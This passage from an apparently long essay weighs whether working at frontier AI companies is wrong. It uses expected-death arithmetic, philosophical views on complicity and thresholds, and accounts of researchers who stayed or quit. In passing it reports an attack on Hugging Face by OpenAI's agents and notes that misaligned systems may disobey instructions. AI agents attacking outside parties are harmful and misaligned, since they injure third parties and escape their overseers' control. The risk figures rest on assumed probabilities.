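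Senior managers don't fit in the table, because one of their decisions can change what thousands of people do. If a chief executive's decision to delay a model lowered the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths, as many as 500 typical new employees would add. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If such a delay came to a vote and the other six founders were each equally likely to vote either way, they would split three to three 31% of the time, so the seventh founder's vote for the delay would prevent about 2.6 million expected deaths. That is more than Shlegeris's figure for the whole company. Most decisions about models never reach a shareholder vote, but the founders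 who also run the company influence those too.

### Does safety work make the figure negative?

In the table, it does as long as the safety researcher's side effects are less than 2.5 times a typical employee's (2.5 × 16,600 = 41,500). Critics of the companies think the side effects are larger than that, or that the benefit is close to zero.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and controlling models also make them easier to sell. Research into a dangerous ability can give other people the idea of building it. Managers can move safety staff onto product work, and those who refuse can be fired. Ellen also thinks a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians.

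The recruiting effect is plausible. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to attract researchers. But in the example, a safety researcher would have to attract two extra typical employees, on top of the 8,300 from speeding up AI, to cancel the good they do. With 200 safety researchers, that is 400 people who joined only because of the safety team and whose jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. That is a lot, though it's possible at a company whose whole reputation depends on safety.

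The more serious worry is that safety research could speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered a safety technique, but 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably sped up the whole field. A method that made dangerous systems arrive one day sooner would add 240,000 expected deaths, about as many as six such safety researchers would prevent in ten years. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of this research reduces the risk overall, but it acknowledges strong disagreement about which research does.

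One reply to Ellen's post is that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, less skilled and less worried people will take them, and the company will still advertise its concern for safety. Ellen answers that this considers only one person's decision. If a whole community stopped recommending the jobs, it would also stop lending the companies its credibility. Both can be right, because a single refusal may make safety research slightly worse and change nothing else, while a thousand refusals could damage the company's reputation and its ability to hire.

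The other criticism is that the 41,500 is far too high. *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one extra researcher won't improve the odds much. It adds that a contract might prevent someone who found something important from taking it elsewhere. If this is right, the benefit is close to zero, and even a small speed-up makes the overall figure positive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the research works, which is a technical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

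### How many people work on safety

For her column, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to count safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3%. The count used a broad definition that included people who protect users' mental health, whose work may have little to do with extinction. Even so, three of the companies said the numbers were too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said its figure "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risk.

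Counting safety staff may be getting harder. OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed the most serious dangers of its models, at the end of July 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, addii ai vertici e team sciolti*. The company says that moving the team's members into other groups builds safety more directly into model development. That could be true, but the move also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the work has grown or shrunk.

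Published research is a poor substitute. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had an AI model sort the titles of three companies' publications and found that the share about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. Others objected that companies rarely publish what makes their best models more capable, so nobody can compare the safety papers with all the capabilities research.

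If the count of 119 is roughly right, one more person increases Anthropic's safety staff by 0.8% but its total staff by only 0.02%, so one safety researcher can plausibly outweigh several ordinary employees if the research works at all. Having so few safety staff also makes each departure more harmful. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes a week in October 2026 in which OpenAI fired three safety researchers and the lead writer of its safety reports resigned.

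### When AI writes the code

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 stock-market filing that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September. This doesn't reduce an engineer's share to a tenth of the usual amount, which would be 3,320 in the worked example, because the company's danger hasn't fallen by nine-tenths and Claude works on what people ask it to. Anthropic also reported that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, so each person may now be responsible for more.

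OpenAI's figures allow a slightly better estimate. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. If an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, each researcher accounts for 4.1 days of work per day. If no one else can direct a departing researcher's agents, the company loses all 4.1 days, and the extra employee's figure stays at 16,600. If colleagues take over the agents, the company loses only the researcher's own day, and the figure falls to about 4,000.

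For now, the truth is probably somewhere in between. Agents still needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. People also set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents do. As other work is automated, more of the human contribution will come from the people who choose the experiments and allocate the chips. Use of the agents is already very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 worth a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used over $7,000.

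Automation should also make ordinary staff more replaceable. If agents do most of the work no matter who manages them, the next candidate might do 99% as much as the person hired, instead of 90%, and the difference a person makes by taking the job would fall from 1,660 to 166. Employees who want to slow the company down would also have less influence, because the company loses less without them. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says staff at these companies have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon".

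Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If automation eventually let a company create the same 166 million expected deaths with only 500 people, the average would rise to 332,000 each, ten times the present figure. Yet for most of those 500, staying or leaving could make almost no difference.

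## When a small contribution to a large risk is wrong

At a total risk of 10%, an engineer at the company in the worked example can cite three figures: an average of 33,200 expected deaths, 16,600 added by one more employee, or 1,660 for taking a job that someone else would do almost as well. None of these figures alone shows that the engineer is doing anything wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades about people who each contribute a little to a great harm, mostly using examples about voting, pollution and meat. They disagree about which figure matters, and some think none does.

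### Miners and gunmen

The average is the easiest of the three to calculate, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should do. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in "moral mathematics". Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Four people are already on their way. A fifth volunteer could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. If the five rescuers split the credit equally, joining counts as saving 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so if the fifth joined them, the ten would die and no more miners would be saved. The Shapley value leads to the same mistake, since it also credits each of the five with 20 lives.

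Dividing the lives saved equally can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose that only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save fifty lives somewhere else. That person's equal share of the miners is 25 lives, but if they leave, all hundred miners die. Parfit's rule for both cases is to compare everything that would happen after each choice, and to ignore how many people contribute to the result.

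Suppose the engineer could prevent 10,000 expected deaths by staying at the company and fixing a flaw in its safety tests that nobody else would fix. The average implies that the engineer should quit, because 33,200 is more than 10,000. Parfit's rule implies that the engineer should stay, because quitting would prevent only 1,660 expected deaths.

Parfit thought it was also a mistake to look only at what each person's act changes. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit therefore holds that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. It has to be the smallest group because a larger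 one could include someone uninvolved, since the man would also have lived if both gunmen and that person had acted differently.

If any one of three AI companies is enough to create the full 10% extinction risk, the smallest group that could reduce the risk by closing is all three. Each company therefore shares in the wrong of creating that risk, even though closing only one would leave it at 10%.

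Another of Parfit's cases suggests when a careful company might be an exception. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X alone is responsible, because Y wouldn't have killed the man if X hadn't poisoned him.

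A company that says it builds dangerous AI only because less careful rivals are doing so is claiming to be like Y. That claim is true only if the company would stop if its rivals did. In the five-company example, company C lowers the total risk as long as the other four continue. If those four stopped and C continued alone, the risk would still be 6%. So unless C would stop too, it belongs to the group that endangers everyone.

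The rule is harder to apply to employees. Suppose the company would have to abandon its dangerous system if 1,000 of its 5,000 employees quit. Any 1,000 would be enough, so there is no single smallest group, and Parfit admits that his rule needs a further claim in such cases. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses a related objection by the philosopher Ben Eggleston. Eggleston argues that Parfit has to accept that merely taking part can matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares.

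Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore the same chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death. The AI engineer's 1,660 expected deaths correspond to a 1 in 5 million chance of killing everyone. That is a fifth as likely as the nuclear accident but would kill more than 8,000 times as many people.

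### One American's emissions

Climate ethicists were doing this kind of arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated how much harm an average American does by emitting greenhouse gases over a lifetime. As Eriksson explains in *Calculating individual contributions to climate change*, Nolt divided America's total emissions by its population and then compared the result with the total harm from climate change. For an American born in 1960, the share came to about one two-billionth of the gases contributing to climate change by 2040. Nolt supposed that climate change would kill or seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years:

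> harm per American = people seriously harmed × one American's share of emissions
>
> = 2 billion × (1 ÷ 2 billion) = 1 person

Since the number of victims could be higher, he concluded that the average American causes the death or serious suffering of one or two people.

Later estimates are mostly lower. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively calculates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about six or seven years if the world responds weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. A study described by Columbia University's State of the Planet estimates that an extra million tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause 226 deaths by 2100, or about 0.3 deaths for one American's lifetime emissions.

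The same study projects 83 million excess deaths from climate change by 2100, which equals the expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction. Billions of people share the emissions, while the five AI companies in the example have 25,000 employees, so the AI risk averages 3,320 expected deaths per employee, far more than the climate figure per person. The comparison is rough because Nolt counted suffering as well as deaths and the AI figure depends on a guess about the risk.

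Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, objects to treating a tiny share of a huge harm as equivalent to a whole death. Giving one person a lethal dose of poison is murder, but dividing that dose among two billion people would hurt hardly anyone. This is a good objection to adding up harmless fractions of a death, but it is weaker against the AI figure, because the engineer slightly raises the chance that everyone gets a full dose.

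Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that individuals have a duty to cut their emissions. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling car just for fun, and finds no defensible moral principle that makes the drive wrong. Climate change would be just as bad without that drive. The Blog of the APA's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016) explains this kind of denial with a strict test of causation, under which an act causes a harm only if it is necessary and sufficient for that harm. One person's driving is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flood 35 years later. Sinnott-Armstrong does allow that it would be morally better to avoid wasteful driving, and that people who regularly drive this way should perhaps feel guilty.

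The strict test would excuse almost everyone at an AI company, including the chief executive, since no one person's work is sufficient to cause extinction. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* objects similarly that if one person's emissions are too small to cause harm, then nobody's emissions cause harm, and it becomes a mystery how emissions in general can be harmful.

That article extends Nolt's calculation to a single 25-mile Sunday drive, which emits 14.1 kilograms of greenhouse gas. At 0.43 person-hours of serious harm per kilogram, the drive does about six hours of harm, which is roughly the same as ruining a stranger's afternoon and can also be described as a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining somebody's life. The calculation uses the average harm per kilogram to estimate the harm from one more kilogram. This is reasonable if nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds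 lie, but not if a catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. People who argue that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway are claiming that AI is the second kind of case.

### Thresholds

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the best-known argument that small contributions count. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order. A customer who can't tell which purchase it will be has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or one chicken on average. The result is the same if the threshold is 100 or 10,000, because the harm grows as fast as the chance shrinks.

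The same reasoning applies to time. By the earlier estimate, one more researcher might bring dangerous AI forward by about three hours and 40 minutes. Suppose the company launches models only on the first day of each quarter. The researcher's work usually doesn't affect the launch date, but about once in 600 cases it lets the company finish in time to launch three months earlier, so the average is still about three hours and 40 minutes.

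Mark Budolfson replies that the expected effect can be far below the average effect when people know roughly where the threshold is. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), he describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000, but the chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy one this month is practically zero, so one more customer has practically no effect on how many he prints.

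AI companies may have similar buffers. If a model can't start training until new chips arrive in June, and the software team always finishes by April, an extra programmer on that team won't make the model arrive sooner. An engineer can often judge this better than a shopper can judge how many chickens a supermarket will order. Someone who works on the main cause of delay can't use Budolfson's argument, and could easily have a larger effect than average.

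Kagan thinks his argument covers even cases where no single act seems to matter. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. Since the victim feels nothing with every switch off and is in agony with every switch on, Kagan argues that some switch must make a noticeable difference. Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that there may be no exact point at which the pain gets worse, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. She added that even if there is such a point, the chance that one act reaches it may be too small for the expected harm to outweigh the act's benefits.

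Her doubt about exact points doesn't apply to extinction, because everyone dying is clearly different from someone surviving. But it may apply to some causes of extinction, such as a gradual decline in a company's caution.

In later work, Nefsky argues that people can help to cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. Their contribution counts as helping if, when they act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people contribute. On this view, an engineer helps to create the danger as long as a shortage of engineers could still prevent the system from being built. This condition is much easier to meet than a requirement that the engineer's work be necessary, and most technical staff at a leading company today probably meet it. Fewer of them would meet it if AI could do the work without them.

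Budolfson points out that if we judge acts only by the difference they make, factory farmers could make it harmless to buy their chickens by producing so many extra that no purchase affected the total, even though this would mean more suffering. Similarly, an AI company could hire two people for every job, so that no employee's departure would slow it down. Each employee could then truthfully claim to make no difference, even though the company would be at least as dangerous as before.

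### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally join in, whether or not their own part changes the outcome. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the raid, because each intended to do his part in it.

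Kutz focuses on whether people share a project. The airmen followed a common plan, but the millions of motorists who warm the planet don't have one, so he needs a more complicated argument to hold them accountable. A company's employees are more like the airmen, because they have managers, deadlines and a common goal, and many own shares in the company. An engineer therefore has a weaker case than a motorist for blaming the harm on strangers who happen to be doing the same thing.

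Budolfson accepts that directly violating someone's rights can be wrong even when it makes no difference to the outcome. For example, someone who joins a gang in beating a victim acts wrongly even if the victim would have suffered the same injuries without them. He doubts that buying a chicken is like this, because one purchase probably doesn't even benefit the farm. An engineer's work is different from a purchase because the company pays for it and uses it to build the AI system.

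But people are complicit only if they take part in a wrong. The airmen knew that the raid's purpose was to burn a city. Nobody at an AI company is trying to kill everyone, and most of the staff presumably hope to prevent it. If building the system is a reasonable risk, the engineer is only helping the company take a reasonable risk. Kutz's argument can extend responsibility from a company to its employees, but it can't show that the company is doing wrong.

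### Risk without consent

One argument that a company is doing wrong is that it has no right to gamble with other people's lives. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who is about to cross a bridge when it starts to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The company in the worked example exposes everyone on Earth to a 2% chance of death from its own systems over ten years. It offers far more than five minutes in return, but unlike the driver, it does not ask the people it puts at risk.

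Some people might accept some risk of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He thinks advanced AI could also protect humanity from other dangers. His limit applies to all AI development combined, though, so a total risk of 10% would be five times his limit.

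Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He doesn't think the rules for medical consent, which would give every person a veto, can simply be extended to engineering on this scale. He concludes that it is impermissible for the companies to keep building more powerful AI when they can't give meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He thinks they keep going because they believe someone else will build it if they don't, but he doesn't accept this as an excuse.

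The implications for one engineer are less clear. The average of 33,200 expected deaths amounts to a 1 in 250,000 chance of death for each person alive, spread over ten years, which is small compared with the other risks of ordinary life. If we consider possible victims separately, each has only a weak complaint against the engineer but a serious one against the company. If we add their complaints together, the engineer's part looks serious too. People who care about consent but dislike adding up small risks can still object to the engineer's job, but they need something like Kutz's view of complicity.

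### Would the same rule forbid driving?

The commenter who dismissed Shlegeris's claim about a million deaths as "just the paralysis argument" was invoking an argument from William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen's *The paralysis argument* (2019). The paper starts from the common beliefs that doing harm is worse than allowing it and that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them.

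MacAskill and Mogensen then imagine a pair of magic dice. Rolling them pays a dollar, and it will either save someone's life or kill someone, with no reason to expect one more than the other. Most people who hold the two beliefs would refuse to roll. Driving to the supermarket is similar, because it slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child and its descendants will cause some deaths and prevent others, for as long as humanity lasts. By the same reasoning, the driver should stay at home and do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd, and suggest that people who want to keep the two beliefs must accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future.

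Shlegeris answered that his point was "a bit stronger than the usual paralysis argument", but didn't say why. There is a good case that it is. Somebody driving to the supermarket has no idea who will die as a result and no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, but the engineer knows of specific ways the company's systems could kill people, and may have read about them in the company's own reports.

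A related defence is that an act is acceptable if it makes nobody's prospects worse. MacAskill and Mogensen don't think this defeats their argument, but it seems to work for the shopper. It also works for the staff of company C if closing C would raise everyone's risk of dying and the staff have no better way to lower that risk. It doesn't work for a company that raises the total risk, except perhaps in relation to old or sick people who would gain more from earlier cures than they would lose from the extra danger.

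It isn't plausible that people may ignore all risks below some fixed probability, although such a rule would avoid paralysis. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button with a chance of killing one person that is just low enough to ignore. If it turns out the button might kill a million people instead, with the same probability, anyone about to press it should reconsider. A more sensible threshold would fall as the number of possible victims rises. It would then be very low for extinction, and a company with a 2% chance of causing extinction would probably be well above the threshold.

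After Shlegeris replied, the commenter added that the case against Anthropic's employees was weaker than the usual paralysis argument, because most of them weren't causing the possible deaths but "just participating in a process that might cause deaths". A person who maintains the payroll system hardly seems to be killing anyone, but harm can count against someone even when it happens through other people's choices and would have happened anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will murder civilians with them and would otherwise buy them from a competitor. Most people think the trader should refuse.

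Unlike the engineer, the arms trader is certain that the customer will commit murder. Responsibility must also have some limit. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* points out that we might blame an arms trader for a murder, but not everyone in the supply chains that made it possible. Someone who designs a model's training is closer to the trader, while someone who runs the office canteen is closer to a distant supplier.

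Some philosophers think a person is less responsible for a harm when a later wrongdoer is more directly to blame. This would reduce the responsibility of an AI company's engineer most if thieves stole the company's model and used it to start a war. It would do so much less if the company's own AI killed everyone, because there would be no later human wrongdoer.

### Wrongdoing and blame

Even if doing the job is wrong, the people who do it may not be equally to blame. Whether an act is wrong can depend on its effects or on the rights of the people it endangers, but blame also depends on what a person knew, intended and could control.

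Few employees can say they had never heard of a danger that their own executives discuss in public. But an employee may not know about a worrying test result that managers have shared only with a small team. An employee who didn't bother to read the company's public risk report is more to blame than one who had no access to the facts.

Blame also depends on whether an employee honestly believes the risk is small. An engineer who has studied the evidence and thinks the total risk is 0.01% believes that the average employee accounts for 33 expected deaths. If the true risk is 10%, the figure is 33,200, and the engineer has made a terrible but perhaps innocent mistake. It is less innocent if the engineer chose to read only reassuring arguments because the job paid well.

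Two people who do the same work can deserve different amounts of blame because of their intentions. One engineer joins an AI company hoping to make it more careful, while another believes the risk of extinction is 10% and doesn't care. Each might add 16,600 expected deaths, but the second is clearly more to blame. The second engineer could deserve blame even if an equally good replacement was available and taking the job therefore added no expected deaths.

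Control varies with seniority. An ordinary engineer can refuse a task, report a problem or resign, but usually can't decide when a model is released. It would be unfair to blame that engineer for a launch in the same way as the executive who ordered it, but the engineer is still responsible for deciding to stay.

Luck complicates the relation between wrongdoing and blame. At a total risk of 10%, the company's system does not kill everyone in 98% of possible futures. If wrongness depends on what actually happens, the engineer may have done nothing wrong in those futures. Kagan notes a similar feature of his chicken example, where most purchases do no harm. He says consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should "condemn" such purchases, but he deliberately doesn't say that every one of them is forbidden. The engineer would find it harder to escape blame for taking the risk, because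 the engineer had the same information whichever future came about.

### The same engineer under each view

Suppose that the engineer does ordinary technical work, that the total risk is 10%, and that the expected deaths outweigh any lives the company's AI might save. Suppose also that a candidate who didn't get the job would do something harmless instead. The table shows whether taking the job is wrong in three situations. In the third, the company lowers the total risk and the engineer's work helps.

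| View | Next candidate would do 90% as much | Next candidate would do just as much | Company lowers the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expected difference matters | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| What the group does together matters (Parfit) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the company would carry on without rivals |
| A harm must depend on the individual (Sinnott-Armstrong) | Not wrong, but perhaps better to refuse | Not wrong | Not wrong |
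| Joining in a wrong is wrong (Kutz) | Wrong if the company is acting wrongly | Wrong if the company is acting wrongly | Wrong if the company is acting wrongly |
| People must consent to the risk | Wrong for the company, and for those who join it | Wrong for the company, and for those who join it | Disputed, since nobody consented but people are safer |
| Any risk of killing is forbidden | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

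The row for Parfit treats the company's employees as a group that acts together, though it is hard to say exactly who belongs to it. The row for Sinnott-Armstrong applies his argument about driving to a case he wasn't discussing. Someone who accepts that argument for a Sunday drive could still reject it for a job with 1,660 expected deaths.

The second column shows how little it helps the engineer to argue that someone else would do the job. That argument changes the verdict only for people who judge the job solely by the expected difference it makes, and only if the replacement would be just as good at it. If the replacement would contribute 99% as much, taking the job still adds 166 expected deaths. Showing that the company lowers the total risk would persuade more people, but that requires comparing the actual world to a world without the company, which nobody can observe.

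The views conflict most sharply over the engineer who can prevent 10,000 expected deaths by staying to fix the safety tests. If only the difference the engineer makes matters, the engineer should stay. If it is wrong to take part in what the company does, the engineer has a reason to leave, even though more people would probably die. Kagan raises this problem for anyone who believes in both group and individual duties, since it isn't clear which should take priority when they conflict. With 10,000 lives at stake, staying seems better, provided the engineer can fix the tests and isn't just looking for a reason to keep the job.

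## Arguments employees give for staying or leaving

Joe Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, but in November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude, its AI model, should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how advanced AI might turn against people. When he announced the move, he said that Anthropic itself could cause, or play an important part in causing, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

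He thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence with today's knowledge is that someone else may otherwise build it. He takes benefits such as cures and wealth seriously, but he doesn't think they justify the risk, and he thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years.

### A good job at a harmful company

Carlsmith thinks the good Anthropic can do as a leading developer outweighs the harm it does by helping to speed up the AI race. The company can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, show other companies better ways of working, give credible evidence of danger, and support regulation. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

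He admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because it has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If many of its safety researchers would otherwise work for governments, universities or rival companies, the world without Anthropic might not look so bad. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing good things at great cost to its business. This caveat affects some of the most valuable things on his list, such as changing course at the right moment, which could be extremely expensive.

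But he thinks a job can be right even if the company isn't good. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the company is doing, so working for a harmful company is harmful. A particular job can still reduce harm, however. In the worked example, the company accounts for 166 million expected deaths, while one more safety researcher prevents 33,200.

Carlsmith accepts that good consequences don't settle whether a job is morally permissible, so he relies on an intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to do safety research at Anthropic. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong. The intuition also covers only some jobs, and it isn't clear that Carlsmith's own is one of them. He concedes that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions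 may do little to prevent.

### If every company reasoned the same way

The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody raced. A possible argument for Anthropic to stop is that it should act as it wishes every racer would act. Carlsmith replies that this principle applies only among parties whose decisions are linked, so that one company's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Some developers have indicated that they would carry on regardless, so Anthropic's decision to stop would not be evidence about theirs.

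In his reply, he explains why Anthropic needn't stop alone, but he doesn't deal with a race in which only some companies reason alike. In the five-company example with a 10% total risk, suppose A, B and C would all stop if they followed the principle, while D and E would continue regardless. D and E are equally likely to be first, and their dangers are 10% and 12%, so the total risk would rise to 11% if neither changed its pace. In Li Gan's model, by contrast, going from five labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 81% to 53%, because the remaining two race less hard. Whether the three careful companies should stop together therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from racing.

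### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon decided he could no longer work under this kind of reasoning. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had changed companies partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. On September 8, 2026, he announced he was leaving both Anthropic and the industry.

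Coxon wrote that his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic stayed for different reasons. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take. He argued that people should try to solve alignment in a hurry only if they are extraordinarily confident that no better course is available.

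He thinks it may be better for American companies to agree on a slower pace, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has made this easier. He doubts that current efforts will prevent a global race, and says that stopping one could require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon and Carlsmith both think the risk is unacceptable and want to restrain the whole industry. Their jobs partly explain why Coxon left and Carlsmith joined. In the worked example, a pretraining researcher like Coxon adds 83,000 expected deaths before any discount for replaceability, so he couldn't easily have argued that his own work reduced the risk while the company's increased it.

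He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had been at the company for four months and that staff must stay for six to keep any shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, but a wish to raise the value of his OpenAI shares would not easily explain his call for a possible ban on better models.

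A fairer criticism is that Coxon offered no evidence of misconduct. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he published no emails, named no project that regulators could shut down and proposed no law. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried that it would have to later. His resignation is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic broke its rules, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because a company can follow all its own rules and still take a risk it has no right to take.

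The publicity around his departure may have mattered more than the loss of his work. If Anthropic replaced him with someone who would do 90% as much, his departure would prevent 8,300 expected deaths in the worked example. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. If that attention lowered the total risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, it prevented another 8,300 expected deaths. The attention could also have done harm. Forlini cites a journalist who feared that such a vague warning would lead to terrible policy.

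### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two of Coxon's colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Hubinger, who had put the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%, said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He said he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

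Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People... This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. It does sound strange to say that your employer may help to kill everyone and then go back to work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* suggests that Coxon and Hubinger faced the same argument, that stopping would only give the lead to someone less worried, and that Coxon rejected it while Hubinger accepted it. But Hubinger and Marks could stay without fully accepting that argument. They work on safety, so they could think that Anthropic should stop and still think that their own work helps as long as the company continues.

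Their position has a different weakness. Marks says that current methods can only nudge AIs towards better behaviour, and that the plan, as far as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors. If this is the best plan available, safety researchers have a strong reason to work where the most advanced AIs are. But the plan also depends on the companies continuing to build more capable AIs, which many of these researchers want to slow down.

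Marks had also signed an open letter in July 2026, along with more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than resigning, and a company can ignore a letter more easily, but signing lets employees ask for a slowdown without giving up research they think is useful.

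### Alex Turner and the seat at the table

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026. Williamson attributes his departure to concerns similar to Coxon's, but Turner (2026) says in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left because Google had agreed to supply AI to the American military without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

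Turner's experience is still relevant to extinction risk, because people who stay at AI companies often say they can influence decisions from inside. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, and gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The final contract contained no binding concession. Turner thinks this may be the clearest ethical line Google's main AI project will ever face. When colleagues say they should stay to keep steering the company, he questions whether they are steering it at all.

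One failure can't show that employees never influence their company, and Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Even a small chance of success could justify staying when the stakes are high enough. If a senior employee has a 1 in 50 chance of winning a delay that lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, staying prevents 166,000 expected deaths. But anyone who uses this argument has to justify the 1 in 50 estimate. Turner's evidence suggests that the chance falls when a government or a competitor is putting strong pressure on the company, which is when a delay would matter most.

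Turner judged that Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers who quit, but might listen if ten hard-to-replace people threatened to leave. Such a threat is difficult to organise because, as Turner explains, a company could offer the most senior members of the group $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would no longer believe that leaving could change anything.

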